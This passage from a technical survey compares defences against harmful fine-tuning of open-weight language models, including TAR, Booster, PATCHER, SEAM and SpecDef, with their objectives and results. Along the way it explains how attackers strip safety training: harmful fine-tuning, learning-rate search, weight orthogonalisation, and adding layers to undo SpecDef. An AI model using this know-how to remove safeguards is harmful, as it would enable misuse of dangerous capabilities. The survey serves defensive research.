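A more direct approach is to attack the model during its own safety training and see what survives. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They borrow from meta-learning, which normally searches for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR searches for starting weights from which harmful tasks are hard to learn:

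min over θ of λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The released weights are θ, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run. E is the average over a set of these attacks. D_TR is harmful text, and the tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived the attack. D_retain is ordinary text. To preserve general ability, the retain loss L_retain combines the model's prediction error on that text with the squared distance between its internal activations and the starting model's. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses.

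The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. They then fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measure L_TR at points during the attack, and use the results to update the original weights. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights when computing this update, because differentiating through all 64 steps would take too many computing resources. They repeated the cycle 750 times to protect against dangerous knowledge. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took eight 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

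Tamirisa and colleagues had better results with an L_TR that makes the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, with probability spread evenly over all possible next tokens, than with one that maximises harmful loss after the attack. Harmful loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack. When they maximised it directly, it was very high for the first few attack steps but then fell quickly. For refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

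| Test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No added defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions, average after 26 attacks | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security questions, average after 24 attacks | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity questions, average after 24 attacks | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge with the biosecurity safeguard, before attack | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts, average after 5 attacks | 72.5% | 63.9% |
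| Conversation score with the refusal safeguard, before attack (out of 10) | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions in the first three rows, so attacks that usually lasted 500 steps failed to recover most of the knowledge. The same attacks brought the score for RMU, the unlearning method, back up to 64.9% on biosecurity. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points, whereas the pretraining filters in Deep Ignorance lowered it by less than two. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals.

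TAR's protection depends on which attacks the developer includes in training. An attack that trained the model first on harmless data and then on harmful data broke earlier versions, restoring biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After the team added a 64-step version of this attack to training, accuracy after the full 500-step attack was 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but attacks they don't include may work better, as some using LoRA-style methods or unusual learning rates did.

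Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected two mistakes. Their ordinary text had contained material on the subjects they were trying to remove, so prompts could extract information on those subjects from the model. A software bug had also made the test attacks use data orders that had already appeared in the model's defence training. After both fixes, the protection was consistent for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the data order.

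### Slowing a single harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, simulate only one step of an attack. Each update on harmful data lowers harmful loss, and they designed an objective that makes this fall smaller:

min over w of f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

f is the alignment loss and h the harmful loss. The gradient ∇h(w) shows how to change the weights w to raise harmful loss fastest, so a step against it is what a harmful update would do. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every simulated step the same length, α. The bracket is therefore the amount by which one harmful step of length α would lower harmful loss, and λ sets how strongly training penalises it.

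Each training step needs three passes through the model: one for the alignment loss, one for the harmful loss at the current weights, and one for the harmful loss after the simulated step. An exact update would also need second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Huang and colleagues leave them out.

Booster needs both safe and harmful answers to harmful questions. Its developers used 5,000 examples of each, but 50 harmful examples worked about as well, with a harmful score of 5.1% after the attack, compared with 54.0% when they used only 20. Their main comparison used Llama-2-7B, which they aligned themselves and then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of film reviews mixed with harmful data.

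| Safety training | Harmful score, 10% harmful data | Harmful score, 20% harmful data | Time for safety training | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.7% | 61.7% | 0.54 h | 49.3 GB |
| RepNoise | 32.1% | 55.5% | 2.69 h | 72.5 GB |
| Vaccine | 28.3% | 55.2% | 1.06 h | 50.5 GB |
| Booster | 8.3% | 25.5% | 1.86 h | 57.9 GB |

All four models scored below 2% when the mix contained no harmful data, so this is a better test of whether a safe model stays safe than the original Vaccine experiment. Booster also worked well on two newer models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews. But its advantage shrank as the attack grew. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, its harmful score was 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary safety training. When the customer's task was general instruction following, Booster reduced the score only from 40.7% to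 36.7%.

The conditions were also favourable to Booster. The defence and the attack used different harmful examples from the same dataset, and the attacker used LoRA with a small learning rate. Booster's settings, λ and α, also need careful tuning. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 pushed the harmful score to 72.4%, worse than with no defence. RepNoise's weak result contrasts with the strong protection reported in its own paper, but the two studies used different starting models, attacks and measures.

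### A high loss after an attack and a small fall during it

Both TAR and Booster simulate a harmful update and then look at the result, and "make the attack less effective" would describe either. An appendix to the Booster paper compares them by reducing TAR to a single attack step:

min over w of f̃(w) − λ h(w − α ∇h(w))

where f̃ is TAR's retain loss. This objective rewards a high harmful loss after the step. Booster's objective penalises the difference between the loss before the step and the loss after it. The two can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, as a small example shows.

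Let the harmful loss be h = ½ad², where d is the distance from the current weight to the harmful optimum, the point where the model has fully learned the harmful data. The constant a sets how steeply the loss rises away from that point. Models A and B both start at d = 2, with a = 1 for A and a = 0.25 for B. For simplicity, both objectives use the same h, although the real TAR uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions for dangerous knowledge.

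In this example, Booster takes a fixed step of length 0.5 towards the optimum, which reduces d from 2 to 1.5. A's loss falls from ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 to ½ × 1 × 1.5² = 1.125, and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.281. The simplified TAR takes a gradient step with learning rate 0.5. The gradient is ad, so the new distance is d − 0.5ad, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for A and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 for B.

| | Model A (a = 1) | Model B (a = 0.25) | Better model by this measure |
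|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss at release | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Fall after a fixed step of 0.5 (Booster) | 0.875 | 0.219 | B |
| Loss after a gradient step with rate 0.5 (simplified TAR) | 0.5 | 0.383 | A |

The two measures disagree because TAR's objective rewards a high loss after the step, while Booster's rewards a small drop in loss. A's loss starts much higher than B's but falls quickly, while B's hardly changes. The disagreement does not come from using different kinds of step. After the fixed step, A's loss of 1.125 is still higher than B's 0.281, so A would also score higher on the TAR measure there.

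Which matters more depends on how long the attack lasts. After a second gradient step, A's loss is 0.125 and B's is 0.293, so B is now better by both measures. If a model becomes usefully harmful once its loss drops below 0.1, an attacker needs three gradient steps for A and seven for B. Simulating only one step can therefore favour a model that becomes harmful sooner, which supports simulating longer attacks, as the full TAR method does.

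If the threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.1, model B's harmful loss would already be below the threshold at release. Booster's penalty alone does nothing to prevent this. A model very close to the harmful optimum would do even better on the penalty, because there would be almost no loss left to remove. Only the alignment loss f keeps the model away from that point, by making refusals likely. Huang and colleagues found that Booster resembled model B in practice, with a harmful loss that began relatively low and fell slowly, while the ordinary model's began high and fell fast.

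The two aims also affect training differently. Huang and colleagues first tried a term like TAR's, with ordinary prediction error as the harmful loss. The loss grew so large that the model collapsed and repeated a single word for every prompt. Limiting the fall in harmful loss instead did not reward raising the loss indefinitely. Some later defences deliberately cause such a collapse, but only when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful data.

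### Conflicting directions, missing refusals and expensive data

Vaccine computes its disturbance without using harmful answers. According to *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), existing methods often use disturbances whose directions conflict with harmful gradients, and training against these disturbances can then help the model acquire harmful features. OASIS removes the part of the disturbance along the harmful gradient. If the disturbance is (3, 4) and the harmful gradient points along the first axis, only (0, 4) remains. The method also concentrates on the layers that matter most for safety, which it selects during training. Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defences across four models. This reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 10% to 4%.

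Vaccine and Booster act on different parts of the model, so combining them is an obvious next step. Huang and colleagues had tried this in the Booster paper, where the combination lowered the average harmful score from 45.1% to 41.2% in a setting with little alignment data. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, examined a similar hybrid in September 2026. Its update is

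g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the gradient on safe answers while Vaccine's disturbance is present, g_h is the gradient on harmful answers, and g̃_h is that gradient after a simulated harmful step. One update costs about four passes through the model.

Akram and colleagues asked whether a single harmful score hides the difference between refusing and giving a harmless answer. In one example from the Vaccine paper, someone asks for the scariest way to discipline a dog, and the protected model recommends praise and treats. A moderation model would rate that answer as harmless, but it wouldn't count as a refusal. They found that the hybrid produced the least harmful content according to OpenAI's moderation tool, while Booster's mechanism alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. The distinction is useful for designing tests, but the experiment is too small to establish the trade-off. It used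 ten prompts and one run per setting, so 50% means five refusals, and one different answer would move the rate by ten points.

Other work changes the data instead of the objective. CTRL, which Liu, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024, curates clean text for training. *Pharmacist* (2025) argues that alignment-stage defences often fail to combine low computation with strong protection. It uses optimisation to select a subset of the alignment examples and trains on that subset. With ordinary safety training, training on the subset was 2.46 times faster than training on the whole set. Because Pharmacist changes only the examples, a developer could in principle combine it with Vaccine or Booster.

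### Simulating longer attacks

If one simulated step can reward the wrong model, simulating hundreds should help, but running a new attack before every defensive update soon becomes unaffordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June 2026, proposes a cheaper way called PATCHER. It runs a long attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many updates. The defender minimises

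α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

L is the alignment loss, θ is the current weights, and δ is the recorded change in weights, or attack vector. α, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, balances refusing after the attack against refusing before it. Unlike the objectives of TAR and Booster, this one contains no harmful loss. It directly optimises for weights that still produce safe answers after δ is added. Harmful answers appear only in the data for the simulated attack.

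In the main version, PATCHER runs 300 attack steps, then 1,000 defensive steps with the same vector, and does this 15 times, for a total of 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would take 4.5 million attack steps.

The team supports this design with a bound on σ, the relative error of the defender's gradient. An error of zero would mean that training moves the weights exactly as it should to reduce alignment loss after the real attack:

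σ ≤ η [M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η²

Here η is the learning rate, and T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and alignment losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the alignment gradient. Lengthening the simulated attack towards the length of the real one shrinks the second part of the bracket, but the first part remains, so matching the lengths does not remove the error. Reusing a vector adds an error that grows with the number of reuses but is multiplied by η², which is very small. The result assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's data and learning rate.

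The results partly match the main prediction. Protection was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and then levelled off. Reusing each vector for longer weakened protection on one benchmark. With a new vector every 500 steps, 11.0% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 18.2% with a new vector every 1,000.

In the main test, the attack updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests, in each of three sets, whose answers received the judge's maximum harmfulness score after the attack.

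| Safety training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

The paper's headline reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% are relative to the second-best method. In this test, that was ordinary safety training, which outperformed Vaccine, Booster and TAR. The PATCHER team's explanation is that most earlier defences prepare the model for the limited changes that LoRA makes and simulate attacks that are too short. However, the team configured the competing methods itself. TAR's very poor scores may partly reflect the set-up, because TAR is meant to strengthen an existing safeguard and these models had no safety training to begin with.

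PATCHER was less effective against unfamiliar data. Its simulated attacks used data from BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful examples in the main test. When the harmful examples came from another dataset, Toxic-DPO, 71.4% of AdvBench requests succeeded, compared with 76.1% under ordinary safety training. Larger fine-tuning datasets also weakened the defence. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 3.32 for Booster. A parallel version took 1.55 hours but needed 91 GB of memory in total instead of 35 GB.

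Training against simulated weight changes also helped against hostile prompts. In a test that involved no fine-tuning, the team compared PATCHER with latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT was part of a combination of defences that failed much sooner than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Like Vaccine, it trains against disturbances of the model's internal activity, but it takes a few steps to find each one. GCG, an automated search for adversarial text, succeeded on 15.0% of AdvBench requests with PATCHER and 47.0% with LAT. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request until it works, had similar success rates with the two defences, at 53.5% and 55.0% respectively.

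## Making harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating

Most defences that simulate attacks aim for a model that still refuses harmful requests after an attack. A developer can instead accept that fine-tuning will remove the refusals and try to keep the attacker from getting a useful model. One way is to tie harmful learning to the loss of general ability, so that a model trained to comply can no longer write a coherent answer. Another is to make the training so slow that the attacker gives up.

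### A collapse one step away

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two unlearning methods, RepNoise and NPO, which try to erase harmful knowledge. They applied each to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples. Both defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the harmful loss had fallen to roughly the level of an undefended model. Yi and colleagues think a capable model can quickly relearn whatever a selective defence removes. They therefore try to remove the model's general ability as well, but only if someone trains it on harmful data.

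In their definition, a collapsed model predicts one fixed word whatever the context. If e is that word ("error" in their examples), the collapse loss on a text of T tokens is

ℓ_collapse(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(e | all text before token t; θ)

This is low when the model gives e a high probability at every position. The safety training then minimises

ℓ_align(θ) + λ ℓ_collapse(θ − α ∇ℓ_harm(θ))

where ℓ_align is the model's error on safe and ordinary helpful answers, and ℓ_harm is the harmful loss. The expression in the last bracket is a simulated harmful step, as in Booster, but CTRAP measures how close that step brings the model to repeating "error" in ordinary conversation. Training looks for weights that work normally but lie one harmful step from collapse. The paper describes the collapse loss as rising during an attack, although by this formula it should fall. The sample answers fit the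 formula: they start with a few normal words and then repeat "error".

After an attack with 500 harmful examples, CTRAP's harmful score was 11.3% on Gemma2-9B, compared with 65.5% for ordinary safety training, and 1.6% on Qwen2-7B, compared with 36.7%. CTRAP was less effective on Llama-2-7B, where the score stayed below 4% with up to 300 examples but reached 30.7% with 500. The attacks all used LoRA and a small learning rate. The method also depends on α, the size of the simulated step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% with α at 0.1, 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.8% at 0.5. Safety training took 2.8 times as long as usual.

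### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, credit the idea of a self-destructing model to Henderson and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023. Their own method, SEAM, works on the direction of the gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, and g_b the gradient on ordinary instructions. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

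ℓ_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways, so minimising it pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions.

When an attacker takes a small step of size η against g_a, the loss on ordinary text changes by about −η(g_a · g_b), where g_b is the gradient of that loss. For example, if g_a = (3, 4) and an undefended model has g_b = (4, 3), their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and a step with η = 0.01 lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.24. The model gets slightly better at ordinary text while it learns to comply. If SEAM has turned g_b into (−4, −3), the cosine is −0.96 and the same step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24.

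A short attack might still finish before the damage adds up. SEAM therefore also raises the model's loss on harmful data in advance, so that the attacker needs more steps, and trains the model on refusals to keep it stable. Without the refusal examples, the model's general ability was close to chance before any attack. SEAM estimates its update by comparing gradients at the current weights with gradients at slightly shifted weights, because an exact update would need second derivatives.

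The team attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples, 20 times at each of five learning rates. In the table, harmfulness is the average score a classifier gave the model's answers, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Attack learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
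| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the low learning rates the model still refused, and at the two highest it produced strings of disconnected words. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. No attack on Llama-2 met both conditions in their main tests, but two attacks on newer models did, leaving Llama-3.2-3B with 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% general ability, and Llama-3.1-8B with 12.6% and 35.5%. Both were still much less harmful than the undefended models, which reached 77% to 78%, but an attacker can try several learning rates and keep the one that works best.

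SEAM also does nothing against weight orthogonalisation, an attack that involves no training and removes from the weights a direction the model uses to represent refusal. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests with SEAM and 99% without it. Training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed model is very hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised its general ability score only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker who has ruined one copy can avoid the repair by starting again from the original download with gentler settings.

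### Unrelated answers to harmful questions

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, try to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning by changing only the data the developer trains it on. They pair about 8,000 harmful questions with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying gets a short biography of a novelist. They use a similarity check to find and replace any relevant answers. The developer then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the pairs, with no simulated attack and no harmful answers.

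Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's earlier answers less likely. In an SDD model, those earlier answers are good general writing, so Chen and colleagues expect an attack to damage the model's general writing ability. Their proof shows only that harmful fine-tuning lowers the general accuracy of a simplified model under some parameter settings. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real language model meets those conditions.

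After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat protected with SDD gave no answers that received the worst grade, compared with 80% for the original model, though answers with less severe grades may still have been harmful. On the version of Llama-2 without safety training, SDD reduced the share of worst-grade answers from 43.3% to 18.1%. The protected chat model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after an attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison does not include an undefended model's MMLU score after the same attack, so it does not show how much of the fall SDD caused.

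Even if no one fine-tunes it afterwards, a model trained with SDD responds to harmful questions with irrelevant answers instead of refusals. Chen and colleagues also trained a variant that outputs a refusal before the irrelevant answer.

### Honest users with difficult data

These defences respond to the gradient, so they can't detect why someone is training a model. Data used for a legitimate purpose can produce a gradient close to that of harmful data. For example, a moderation company may want to train a model on real abuse, and a poison control centre may want to train one on questions about toxic doses.

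With SEAM, fine-tuning could improve a customer's task while making the rest of the model worse. Using the vectors from the earlier example, suppose the customer's data has the gradient (0, 5), whose cosine with the harmful gradient (3, 4) is 0.8. A step with η = 0.01 lowers the customer's own loss by about 0.25 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.15.

Most tests on honest users avoid this problem because their data is nothing like harmful data. Yi and colleagues used film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, and average accuracy stayed within a percentage point of that of models with ordinary safety training. Chen and colleagues used everyday conversations, after which the protected chat model's MMLU score rose slightly.

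In a more relevant test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, each with a helpful answer. The model's wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, it still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, and its general ability did not suffer. But they used LoRA for this test, and in their main LoRA attacks even harmful data reduced general ability only to about 48%. Because SEAM's self-destructive effect is so weak under LoRA, the test provides little evidence about what would happen to an honest user who updates all the weights. The prompts also didn't cover actual abuse or toxicology, which would be harder cases.

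Accidental contamination looks less worrying, because a customer who unknowingly uploads some harmful examples would probably still get a working model. When a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, the SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for a model without the defence.

### How curvature limits the speed of learning

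Collapse lets the model learn from the attacker's fine-tuning but attaches a penalty. A defence can instead interfere with the learning itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far this interference can go, using the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

Take a loss with two weights, u and v:

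½(Lu² + v²)

The curvature is L in the direction of u and 1 in the direction of v. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. If η is larger than 2/L, u flips sign and grows with each step, so training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights, even if the attacker only cares about v. With η = 1/L, v halves in about seven steps when L = 10, but takes about 6,900 steps when L = 10,000.

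The same dependence appears in general results. For a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss, Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients. It gets within ε of the lowest loss after

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the starting weights, θ* is the optimum and L is now an upper limit on the curvature. Making L 10,000 times larger makes this number about 100 times larger. These formulas give a number of steps that is enough, though, and a particular attack can finish sooner. A larger L makes slow training likely but does not prove that every attack will be slow.

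Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker before settling on curvature. A developer could put the model in a poor local minimum, where every small change makes the harmful loss worse, but such points are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. Moving the weights far from the harmful optimum has not worked well, because pretraining already leaves them close to the solutions of many tasks.

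### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

Their method, SpecDef, increases curvature by enlarging some of a weight matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then adds a layer that shrinks the result by the same amount, so the model's answers do not change. An example with a single number in place of each matrix shows why this slows training. Let the output be c × w × x, with x = 1, w = 2 and c = 1. Multiplying w by 10,000 and dividing c by 10,000 leaves the output at 2. But for a squared-error loss, ½(cwx − y)² with target y, the curvature in c is (wx)², which rises from 4 to 400 million. The largest stable learning rate for c therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.000000005.

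Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough, any learning rate large enough for the model to learn also makes training diverge. The defence SpecDef needs no training and takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Protected models' scores on standard tests changed by at most one point.

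Rosati and colleagues then tried to restore biological knowledge to models that had unlearned it or had learned little of it because their pretraining data was filtered. At a learning rate of 0.00003, models protected by any of the ten earlier defences they tested, including TAR and RepNoise, passed 60% on WMDP-Bio within about 130 steps. Some of these defences had seemed effective at a lower rate. For example, the model protected by TAR still scored 31% after 510 steps at 0.000001. With a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef made training diverge within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried.

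Smaller multipliers can help the attacker. In a separate test on harmful questions, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps to become harmful at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average was 33 steps, and the model still ended up harmful, although at least one of the three runs counted as diverged. The attack used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and larger gradients can speed up the attack as long as training remains stable. Only a multiplier of one million made every run diverge at every learning rate.

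SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues recommend it for preventing accidental damage to safety training, but even for that use this is a serious drawback, because a user who cannot train the model will probably choose another. They suggest that later methods could limit the slowdown to particular kinds of data.

### The limit on slowing an attacker

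The paper's main result is negative and has two parts. The first is that any change that can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers the same must work through the weight matrices. The proof assumes that inputs are bounded and that the activation functions between the matrices, and their first two derivatives, do not greatly amplify what passes through them. Rosati and colleagues extend the proof to common architectures under further technical conditions.

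The second part shows how an attacker can undo the change. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, which spread the enlargement over several matrices. The defender can easily make M enormous, but even with M = 1,000,000,000, choosing k = 4 reduces the largest value to about 178.

A test on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B used multipliers of 100,000, one million and one billion, which took one, two and three added layers to undo. In each case, training worked when the remaining multiplier was about 316 or less and diverged when it was 1,000 or more. Undoing the defence on every layer took more memory and time. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, the attacker had to make the protected model about ten times larger to undo a multiplier of ten million. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB, and each step took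 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Even this is not a guaranteed minimum for the attacker's effort, since the theorem gives a number of layers that is enough and an easier attack may exist. One does exist for SpecDef, where the attacker can recover each original matrix by multiplying the enlarged matrix by the layer that compensates for it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to disguise the extra layers, so the attack effort they measured applies to a better-hidden version that nobody has built.

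The paper concludes that no defence can give a security guarantee by controlling the speed of convergence alone. Its theorem supports this for methods that raise curvature, but for the other two ways of slowing an attack the paper relies on earlier research, not a proof. The result largely does not cover collapse defences, because they depend on the direction of the gradients and can work even if harmful training is fast. The paper also does not rule out protections from ordinary computer security, such as hardware that verifies what software is running, or encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights.

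### Sealing the paths that new knowledge would take

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to slow learning in one subject only. Preemptive unlearning prepares a model to resist learning something it may never have known, from data the developer has not seen, whereas ordinary unlearning removes something the model already knows.

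The method, published in September 2026, uses a property of the gates inside many language models. A gate computes a number u from its input and applies the SiLU function, u/(1 + e^(−u)). The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so the same training example changes the weights about 1,200 times less at u = −10.

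Training has three stages:

1. The developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample data from the forbidden subject.
2. They compare the copy with the original and select the gates whose u values rose most.
3. They return to the original weights and train those gates to have strongly negative values on the sample data. The loss for this stage also suppresses forbidden answers and preserves performance on ordinary text.

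The sample data helps only if the attacker's data would use the same gates. In a preliminary experiment, the two sets of gates overlapped considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Blocking updates through the top 10% of gates reduced what the model learned from the attacker's data by 24%, which suggests that most of the learning can happen without them.

The main test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The models had learned facts about 180 of these authors, and facts about 20 others were forbidden. Li and colleagues gave the defender ten questions per forbidden author and the attacker ten different ones. They also ran an easier version in which both had the same questions. The table shows how much of the forbidden answers could be extracted after the attack, using the highest score among checkpoints that kept at least 90% of the model's usefulness.

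| Model | No defence | Sealed, attacker has separate data | Sealed, attacker has the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 27.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 86.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their method came first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons, but the absolute figures are less encouraging. With separate data, sealing gave practically no protection to the largest Qwen model and left the largest Llama model worse than with no defence. The low score of 3.8% for Llama-3.2-3B comes from the table's exclusion of higher-scoring checkpoints that had lost too much general usefulness, not from slower learning. After five passes over the data, the sealed model's extraction score was 19.9%,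 compared with 19.4% without a defence.

The method did better at keeping removed knowledge from returning. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 34.1% after 125 attack steps, compared with 65.4% for the original model, again with separate data for defence and attack. RMU, the older unlearning method, had nearly the same accuracy, at 34.8%. Rosati and colleagues had undone RMU in about 40 steps on a different model at a slightly higher learning rate, so this attack may have been too weak to reveal a difference between the two methods.

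Sealing still allowed training on harmless data. On three models, the loss after two passes over such data was within 0.005 of the undefended model's. But sealing only partly closed the selected gates, reducing their average slope on the attacker's data by about 23%.

### What a higher price buys

Rosati and colleagues argue that a defence that only makes an attack harder can still deter people with little skill or computing power, though not a state that wants help with weapons. Rosati's 2024 paper calls this weak resistance, meaning that the defence only has to last until the attacker's budget runs out.

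The budget argument is hard to make for refusals because the attack is so cheap to begin with. Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents, so a defence that made their attack 100 times more expensive would still leave it under 20 dollars. The extra memory needed to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2 would still fit on a gaming graphics card. In that case skill is a bigger obstacle than money, since the attacker has to know that adding layers helps. But once one person works this out and publishes the code or the retrained weights, everyone else can reuse them. An attacker can also switch to an undefended model of similar ability, so the defence is most useful when the defended model can do something that no other open model can.

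Making harmful fine-tuning harder makes more sense against accidental loss of safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't going to add layers or search for a learning rate that gets around a defence, so even a modest defence could preserve the model's refusals. For this use, the defence has to leave ordinary training intact. SEAM and gradient sealing did so in their tests, but SpecDef does not.

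## Changing how the model is fine-tuned

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can defend the model during training rather than rely on defences built in beforehand. It can restrict how the customer's data changes the model, add examples of refusals, or use different prompts during and after training. It could also filter the data or give some examples less weight, but the methods in this section do neither. In most tests of these methods, a customer hides harmful examples in an ordinary dataset, and the provider has a small set of harmful questions with safe answers.

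### Protecting the first words of the answer

The simplest restriction is a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned model and the aligned one. LDIFS, which Huang and colleagues date to August 2023, penalises changes in the model's internal representations. It was designed to prevent forgetting in general and tested on image classification. Such a penalty treats all changes alike, although some affect safety much more than others.

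Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when the team started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first tokens most. Training the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 76.4% in four updates.

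Their defence, constrained fine-tuning, makes the opening of an answer harder to change than the rest. It minimises

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ)

where rₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token t of the target answer, divided by the probability that the aligned model gave it. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and βₜ sets how strict the constraint is at position t. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

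wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

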